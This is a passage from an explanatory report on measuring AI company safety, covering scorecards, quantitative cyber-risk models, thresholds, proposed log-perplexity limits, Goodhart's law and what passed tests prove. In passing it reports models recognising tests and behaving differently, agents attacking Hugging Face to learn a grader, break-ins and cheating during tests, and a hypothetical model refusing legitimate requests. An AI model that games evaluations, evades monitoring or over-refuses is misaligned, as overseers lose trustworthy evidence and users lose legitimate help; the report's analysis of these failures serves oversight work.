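| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

These scores are expert judgements organised by indicators, not measurements. Each reviewer combines four to ten indicators in their head, which Dawes found to be the step experts do worst, and only the averaging follows a formula. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C+ agreed or whether some gave an A and others a D.

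Small differences in the scores mean very little. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a company's grade by a whole letter, its overall score would change by 0.04. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It is also more than OpenAI's decline from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28, which put it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Larger changes deserve more attention. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47.

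The reviewers' written findings are often more informative than the grades, and readers can check them against the published evidence without accepting the grades. The reviewers report that no company ran human uplift trials (experiments like the one with laboratory novices) on the flagship models in the index, and that almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

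### How much the weights matter

Giving existential safety the same weight as information sharing is a choice, and someone who worries mainly about catastrophe would choose differently. The published letters allow a rough test of how much this matters. The middle column below averages the six letters equally, and the last gives half the weight to existential safety and a tenth to each other domain:

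| Company | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | Half the weight on existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.57 |

All three companies score lower, but their order stays the same. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.45 to 0.27, while OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind grows slightly. These figures are approximate because each letter grade covers a range of scores. The institute seems to round down (Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, although a B- is worth 2.7), which would explain why all nine published scores are higher than the letters imply.

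Rounding cannot have changed the order, however. Since the published score is an equal average of the domains, the reweighted score is exactly

0.6 × published score + 0.4 × existential safety score

To overtake Anthropic on this formula, OpenAI would need an existential safety score at least 0.57 higher than Anthropic's. Both companies have a D+, and the range from D+ to the next grade is only 0.4, so their scores can't differ by that much. Google DeepMind is behind OpenAI on both parts of the formula.

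The lower rankings change more easily. Leaving out the current harms category, in which xAI failed and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, could move xAI from seventh place to fifth.

### Scoring the written commitments

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, uses a much more explicit method. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates twelve companies solely on their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each with a checklist and a fixed weight. For every company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passage, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

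Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

Fixed weights still reflect someone's judgement, but readers can test how they affect the ranking. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. Anthropic ranks first only because it scores 49% on risk governance, compared with OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would rank first. Readers cannot run this test on the indicators within a domain of the AI Safety Index, because each reviewer weighed them privately.

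The two scorecards also measure different things. SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the AI Safety Index placed Google DeepMind well ahead overall. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, and that broader scorecards also count research and other documents. The scorecards are not fully independent either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings.

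A score depends heavily on the standard used. An earlier scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 recommended policies, and the best company met 82% of them. SaferAI's best score is 34% because SaferAI compares a young industry with standards that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop. Neither percentage measures how safe a company is.

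### What two raters could reproduce

For some indicators in the AI Safety Index, two people working separately from the same evidence would almost certainly reach the same answer. These include whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whether it has published its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), and whether it has published its whistleblowing policy. Other researchers could rerun the public safety benchmarks in the current harms domain and should get similar results.

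Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, breaks transparency into 100 yes-or-no indicators and counts the yeses. This makes the result easy to check, but the index covers only disclosure, so a company could earn points by fully describing its poor practices.

SaferAI's scores should be fairly reproducible too, because readers can see the quoted passage behind each one. But raters could still disagree about whether a criterion is "partially addressed", which scores 25%, or "moderately addressed", which scores 50%. For a criterion of average weight, that difference changes the total by about 0.4 points, so three such disagreements in the same direction would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Several researchers reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how much raters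 working separately would have differed at first.

Two raters using the index would probably differ most on the questions people most want answered, such as whether a company has a credible strategy for existential safety or whether its employees feel able to report problems. In the governance domain, the institute's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

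### Paperwork, politics and open models

Critics say that scorecards reward companies for paperwork. The Future of Life Institute largely concedes this. It relies mostly on public information, assumes that official reports are truthful, and cannot always tell secretive companies from careless ones. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that a good disclosure score does not show how a model behaves.

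The grades are consistent with the criticism, since no company has a better grade for information sharing than any company ranked above it in the table. The scores alone don't show whether careful companies simply disclose more or whether disclosure raises all the other grades by giving reviewers something to credit.

One good reply is that outsiders can hold a company only to commitments it has published, and California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Another is that scorecards can bring out new information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies made important new details public by answering the institute's survey. But openness can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and the reviewers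 criticised what it disclosed.

Some indicators also reflect the institute's own positions. One is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If all ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on both would gain 0.13 points, which is too little to change the order of the top four but could change the order below them. For example, Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, is 0.01 points behind Z.ai, which did.

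The choice of reviewers may matter more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given better grades for existential safety. It is harder to say whether it would have ranked the companies differently, since a reviewer who grades all companies equally harshly doesn't change their order. The institute could help answer this by publishing each reviewer's grades, even without names, or by adding reviewers who doubt that AI poses an existential risk.

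Mistral, which ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. It said that its customers add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and a company that gives its models away can do little to prevent this. But removing safeguards is a real danger, and whether the benefits of openness outweigh it is a policy question that cannot be resolved by a grade.

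Openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher. A company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, Mistral promised a safety framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published one. NDTV reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said Mistral had ignored repeated requests to answer the survey.

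### Do high scores predict good conduct?

A written commitment is a proxy for what a company will do when keeping it would hurt its business. Promises to pause have been the clearest test so far. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that the institute's reviewers describe as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

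Those are the four highest-ranked companies in the index, so a high score for commitments did not guarantee that the commitments would last. This does not show that high scorers are less trustworthy, because a company that never promised to pause has no promise to weaken. SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to the policy that the company replaced. Anthropic then issued three more versions by the end of May, so any rating of the text goes out of date quickly.

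The grades did not reflect the retreat either. One reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The rise may be small, and the panel had gained a new member. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes external review, which may have earned credit. A single grade can combine a weaker promise with better procedures, but someone who followed only the grade would have thought Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

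Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally gives a model's test results, although the company's framework at the time committed it to sharing those results. An early draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final version of the framework, published a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

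The break-ins during security tests in 2026 are harder to interpret. They involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the index's top three. The reviewers could not have considered most of these cases, because the companies disclosed them after 3 June. These companies also run many of the tests in which such incidents occur, so a company that tests less and never searches its records would appear to have fewer incidents, even though it might be more dangerous.

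The models of the index's top two companies also had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, which gives the index some support. But the index ranks only nine companies, so a correlation between their scores and later conduct would have to reach about 0.67 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers would first need a fair measure of conduct, such as the share of due commitments that each company kept.

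Auditors with access to company records could help scorecard-makers compare what companies promise with what they do, provided that the auditors are free to publish their findings. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

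## Turning indicators into risk estimates and limits

Auditors who can see a company's records still need a way to decide how much risk is too much. A test score isn't enough, because it measures neither the probability nor the amount of harm. Quantitative risk modelling is meant to estimate how much harm would follow if people who might misuse a model with that score had access to it.

The approach comes from engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, divided a nuclear accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that this works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. They held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on the best methods.

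### From a test score to expected harm

SaferAI, the non-profit that also rates companies' safety frameworks, has published one of the first full methods for turning indicators into risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to hacking.

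The modellers start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations. They drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, give preference to attacks that have been common in the past, and end up with nine. For each scenario they estimate four factors:

expected yearly harm = N × f × P × D

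N is the number of attackers, f is how many attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. An attempt fails if any essential step fails, so P is itself a product:

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the one before. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and include breaking into a network and moving between its computers. Experts find a narrow step easier to judge than a whole attack, and a detailed model shows where a defence would help most. But a long list of steps leaves out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole might allow for.

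The modellers first estimate every factor as it would be without AI, using attack data and past cases, and ask a specialist to review the figures. They tested one reviewer by replacing three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, with false ones. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

The modellers then use a benchmark as evidence about AI, ranking its tasks by difficulty and selecting about five. For each task, they ask experts to estimate a factor's value if attackers had full access to an AI model that could reliably do that task and everything easier, but not much beyond it. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again.

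Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Many runs produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

### An invented example

Suppose that 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The expected harm is $10 million a year. Experts then judge that a new AI model would attract another 50 attackers and raise the success rate to 3%:

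| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm each year | $10 million | $45 million |

An attack with five steps, each with a 40% chance of success, succeeds about 1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 50%, the attack succeeds just over 3% of the time, so a modest improvement at every step roughly triples the success rate. Experts who overestimate each chance by ten percentage points would likewise triple their estimate for the whole attack.

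Now suppose that each of the four factors could be three times too high or three times too low. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of factors. The product is uncertain by a factor of

3^√4 = 3² = 9

The true figure could then be between $5 million and $405 million. If all the errors were in the same direction, perhaps because an expert was pessimistic about everything, the factor would be 3⁴, or 81, and the range would be about $0.6 million to $3.6 billion. The simulation draws all its factors from one expert at a time partly to preserve such patterns.

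Comparisons are more reliable than totals. If an analyst misjudges the damage per attack, the same error affects the estimates with and without AI, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. In the example, harm rises 4.5 times because there are 1.5 times as many attackers and they succeed three times as often. If each of those multipliers could independently be off by a factor of 2, harm would rise between about 1.7 and 12 times. That whole range is an increase, although the level of harm remains uncertain. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using their cyber results to compare risks and set priorities, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

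### What the cyber study found

Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, in which moderately skilled attackers use ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

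According to these estimates, the AI available in late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical model that could do every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks would raise it much further. Current AI made the biggest difference to phishing by amateurs, since it can research victims and write personalised emails. The main factor behind the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

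Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would slow down or mislead attackers. That may be true, but part of the fall came from the way Claude expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the study uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

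In an invented example, a factor has a most likely value of 2, a range from 1 to 15 and an average of 4. If Claude keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the average falls to 2. Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the estimates without AI, so the calculated harm could fall even where Claude expected AI to change very little.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates differed most for the most capable AI, where a limit would matter most. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level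 of capability.

Experts did not always express more uncertainty when their best guesses were far from the group average. For each expert, the researchers correlated the width of the ranges with the distance of the best guesses from that average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Experts near the low end were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

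Claude's probabilities in the ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low gives a result 11 times too small, and the human estimates of the increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times as high as Claude's. If the humans were right, Claude's estimates for the eight scenarios probably understate the danger. But experts also greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the biology laboratory trial, so the human figures are not a safe standard either.

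The study assumes that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders do not improve their own methods, both of which exaggerate the harm. It also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes its estimates down. Its authors think they may have captured rare, enormous losses poorly.

In principle, the exercise doesn't have to be repeated for each new model, because anyone can look up the model's score in the existing estimates. This works only while the benchmark still has tasks that models can't do. In the study, the current level was a model that completed 55% of Cybench, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. Once models can do every task, analysts need a new benchmark and a new round of expert estimates.

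### Where measurement ends

The final figure looks like a measurement because it is in dollars and comes out of a simulation. Most of what goes into it is not:

| Part of the estimate | Source |
|---|---|
| The AI model's benchmark score | Measured |
| Difficulty of Cybench tasks | Measured by how fast the quickest human team solved them |
| Difficulty of BountyBench tasks | Judged by a language model, with an expert's check |
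| Harm without AI | Partly measured, from patchy attack records, and partly judged |
| What a given score does to each factor | Judged |
| Attackers' access to the AI model | Assumed to be unrestricted |
| The combined result | Calculated |

Estimating real attacks from a score relies entirely on judgement, and running more simulations adds no evidence about how the two are related. Trials that compare attackers with and without AI could provide some evidence, but nobody can run a realistic trial of a state intelligence service.

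Splitting the judgement into parts still helps. Someone who doubts the $45 million in the example can say whether the number of attackers or the success rate looks wrong, while a critic of the word "dangerous" has nothing so specific to dispute. Splitting also lets a formula combine the parts, and it produces some predictions that can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues describe a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly losses do not change, its makers know that they have something to fix.

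### What a threshold can apply to

Under a capability threshold, a developer must act once a model can perform a specified task, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm or on the probability of a given harm. Regulators could also set a threshold on safeguards, such as a minimum amount of money an attacker would have to spend to break them.

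The choice can reverse a decision. In the invented example, suppose safeguards block four-fifths of the extra harm. Expected harm is then $10 million plus a fifth of $35 million, or $17 million. Under a risk limit of $20 million, the developer could release the model with its safeguards but not without them. A capability threshold would give the same result with or without the safeguards, so the developer would have to decide separately which safeguards were enough. A safeguard threshold might require only that safeguards block four-fifths of the extra harm, regardless of whether the remaining fifth was $7 million or $7 billion.

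In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made the original argument about whether companies should rely on risk thresholds or capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people want to limit, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

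The cyber study supports their caution. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 9, a developer who wants to be confident that harm is below $100 million needs an estimate below about $11 million, which is barely above the harm without any AI in the example. America's aviation regulator sets a much stricter limit, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aviation can manage this because manufacturers can test their parts and airlines fly enough hours to reveal many errors in the calculations. AI developers have no comparable record of outcomes.

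The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly follows the same compromise. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk to the definition. They must also model and estimate the severe risks that the code lists, such as biological weapons and loss of control, but they can express the estimates in words. The code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, as Jackson and colleagues note. Two companies could therefore comply with very different analyses. (Murray is also an author of the workshop paper, so its sympathy for quantitative models is not independent support for his method.)

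Company frameworks typically require certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain ability. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never estimates the risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. However, a company could not learn this with much precision from their method either, because the method does not yet include safeguards.

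### How companies reach a verdict

OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra show how much judgement a capability threshold involves. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

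The April 2025 version of the framework reserves the Critical level for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Testers can count the flaws a model finds and the systems it breaks into, but OpenAI's staff had to judge whether the test systems were as well defended as real ones and how many systems count as "many". They then had to judge whether restricted access made the release acceptable.

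The two announcements also required different levels of evidence. OpenAI needed only inconclusive evidence to say that it could not rule out the Critical level, but to name Astra as Critical it had to decide that the evidence was sufficient. In August, before making that decision, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. A company that waited for sufficient evidence would leave its most uncertain cases with the weakest protection.

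Anthropic describes its view of overall risk in a phrase, which changed from "very low" to "low" between two of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Tests produce numbers about what a model can do and how it behaves, but Anthropic's staff choose the phrase. Readers can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but not by how much. The chance of a disaster, in its view, could have gone from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

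Murray and colleagues criticise predictions that use words like "significantly" because they are so hard to prove wrong. The same criticism applies to calling a risk "low". A developer that distrusts exact probabilities could instead use broad numerical bands, each covering a tenfold range or more, as in another team's method that Murray and colleagues describe. An auditor could then challenge the band, and the developer would not have to claim more precision than it has.

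### The case for common limits

So far each developer has set its own thresholds and decided when a model crosses them. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would apply limits to competitors as well. Developers would agree on a limit that combines log-perplexity (a base model's average error in predicting text) with other measurements, and would not pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Free Press Journal reports that one possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. After reaching it, developers could continue to the next limit.

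Pachocki's main argument is about timing. He expects audits of model behaviour to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve. If he is right, developers who decide case by case will have the least reliable evidence when they need it most. A limit they had agreed beforehand would not depend on an audit finding no problems.

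Competition is another argument for shared limits, which would reduce the advantage of a less cautious rival. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to show that they can monitor their models before they pass the first threshold, but concedes that applying the standards will always require some judgement.

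The proposal has some support outside OpenAI. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls log-perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. A colleague of hers is unsure that it is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's company scorecard have also called for quantitative thresholds, which would be harder for a company to reinterpret once a model was ready.

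No limit exists yet. Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that the proposal could help achieve the aims of the White House accord that AI companies signed in September, but the accord is voluntary. The external auditors whom developers must hire by 31 December might be able to check the scores, if their contracts allow it.

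Even a well-enforced cap would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that when the log-perplexity of their base models stays the same, openly available reasoning models gain capability about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years under a cap would bring about as much progress as one year without it, and possibly as much as 18 months. Ivanov is not sure it would. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into later training, which might make a cap even less effective.

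A binding limit would also give developers a reason to manipulate the score. A company at 0.69 could avoid a limit of 0.70 by switching to a tokenizer that produces 10% fewer tokens, which would raise its reported score to about 0.77. Regulators could prevent this by measuring error per character, but they would find it harder to stop a company from training on text unlike the test, which would worsen its score without making the model less capable in other ways.

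The measurement also would not determine where to set the limit. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score, so choosing between 0.70 and 0.65 is a judgement about risk, although compliance with the chosen limit could be measured.

### The case against automatic rules

Sarma and colleagues warn against using indicators as automatic "trip wires". The triggers they propose would prompt governments to reconsider their plans but would not fix the response in advance. They treat a forecast or an indicator as only one input to a decision, because people also differ in their aims, their options and how much risk they will accept. They would also match the response to the kind of evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether that changes the balance between attackers and defenders, while workforce policy can wait for visible effects on jobs.

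The indicators themselves are unreliable, which supports this caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 or 71 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Under an automatic rule with a 24-hour limit, the model would have passed with the first figure and failed with the second, so a technical choice about scoring would have determined whether OpenAI could go on.

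Anthropic gave related reasons when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. It had found that when models came close to a capability threshold, the science of evaluation was not always good enough to determine clearly whether they had crossed it. It also argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

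A common limit would address Anthropic's second argument if it actually bound the company's competitors. It would do less to address the first, because an agreement among all developers does not make an ambiguous test result clearer. Log-perplexity is less ambiguous than most tests of dangerous abilities, which is much of its appeal, but it is also less directly related to any particular danger.

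A rule can make a pause automatic but temporary, which narrows the dispute. Developers could agree, for instance, to stop for 60 days whenever a model crossed a limit, while outside reviewers checked the measurement and the safeguards and decided whether work could resume. A false alarm would then delay work by two months, but a developer under pressure from its investors could not decide alone that the alarm was false.

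The finding that clinicians overruled formulas too often is some evidence for making rules hard to set aside. But those formulas had been validated against known outcomes, and nobody has tested log-perplexity against harm, so a developer who wanted to ignore the limit might well be right about the risk. The stronger reason for letting somebody else decide is that the developer would profit from ignoring the limit.

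## Arguments about what indicators cannot show

A developer that would profit from ignoring a limit would also profit from seeming safer than it is, so safety scores are likely to become less reliable as more depends on them. Some critics argue that even honest scores from today's models are poor evidence about the far more powerful systems that worry them most.

### Four ways a measure can fail

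Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms. In all of them, someone has a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and selects or rewards whatever does well on the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that misbehaves least in an audit. That version is probably better than average, but its result was probably also partly luck, so users should expect it to behave a little worse than it did in the audit.

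In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among existing models, those that refuse more harmful requests may well be safer. But a developer that pushed this refusal rate to 100% could end up with a model that also refuses legitimate requests from nurses and chemists, some of whom would switch to a rival model with no safeguards. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, notes that this form is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change at the extremes is sharp.

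Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a program that scores a chatbot's answers may learn to give longer answers higher scores. A chatbot trained to get high scores from that program will write longer answers that are no better.

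Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In AI, the other agent may be a developer that trains on questions resembling a safety test, or the model itself. The 2022 paper says its experiments probably did not capture this form, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. By 2026 models could recognise many tests, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how a grader worked.

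Indicators can mislead in several ways, and the remedies differ. People can discount high scores to allow for luck, and run experiments to check whether raising a proxy also improves what it stands for. Keeping test questions private makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test, but does not stop a model that recognises the test from behaving differently during it. Relying on human impressions instead would not avoid the problem, because developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and a chatbot can learn to please the raters.

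### How much of a high score is real

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

score = safety + noise

where safety and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. A score of zero is then average. For normal variables, the best estimate of safety from the score is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of safety and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is unrelated to safety, that covariance is just the variance of safety, and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. The expected safety of a model with score m is therefore

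E[safety | score = m] = m × var(safety) / (var(safety) + var(noise))

If true safety and test noise have equal variance across models, half of an apparent lead is real on average, so a model that scores 10 points above average is expected to be 5 points safer than average. Averaging two tests with independent errors halves the variance of the noise, which raises the real share of the lead to two-thirds.

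A score with this kind of noise is still useful. If the noise and the models' true safety have equal variance, the highest-scoring of 20 models will typically be about 1.3 standard deviations safer than average, compared with about 1.9 for the safest of the 20.

Deliberate gaming does more damage than random error because it may not average out. If every developer inflates its score by 10 points, the ranking stays the same, but more models pass a fixed threshold and the industry seems to have improved. If some developers inflate their scores more than others for reasons unrelated to safety, gaming adds noise to the ranking. When gaming, measurement error and real differences in safety all have the same variance, on average only a third of a developer's measured lead reflects a real difference in safety.

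The developers with the least safe models may also game the most, since they have the most to hide. Suppose that, compared with the average developer, each one inflates its score by b points for every point of safety its model lacks. Then, measured from the average,

score = (1 − b) × safety + noise

When b is 1, the score is pure noise. Above 1, the models with the best scores tend to be the most dangerous.

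Assuming a normal distribution also favours the indicator, because under it a higher score always means more expected safety. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which doing so is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

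Leaked test answers could cause large errors of this kind. Suppose one model in 1,000 has seen the answers and so scores four standard deviations above average. Only about one in 31,000 models that had not seen the answers would score that high, so such a score is roughly 30 times as likely to come from a leak as not. An extraordinary score should therefore be investigated before anyone treats it as good news.

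### What a passed test proves

Many safety tests end in a verdict rather than a score. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after it passes or fails. Suppose that 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones pass the test. Then

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935 ≈ 8.6%

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.020 / 0.065 ≈ 31%

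Passing the test barely lowers the probability that a model is dangerous, because dangerous models usually pass too. Failing it triples that probability, but more than two-thirds of the models that fail are safe, so a developer that calls a failure a false alarm will often be right.

Passing ten such tests would lower the probability to about 2% if the tests failed independently. They might not, since a dangerous model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others. Using a better test helps more than using more tests. If only 10% of dangerous models could pass it, a single pass would lower the probability to 1.2%.

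Nobody knows how often dangerous models pass a safety test. Researchers can estimate the rate by building models with hidden faults and counting how many the test catches, but planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

The result also depends on what people believed beforehand:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
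| 10% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% | 80% |

Two people can agree on how good a test is and still disagree about whether a model that fails it is probably dangerous, if one of them initially put the chance of danger at 1% and the other at 50%.

### No fire alarm

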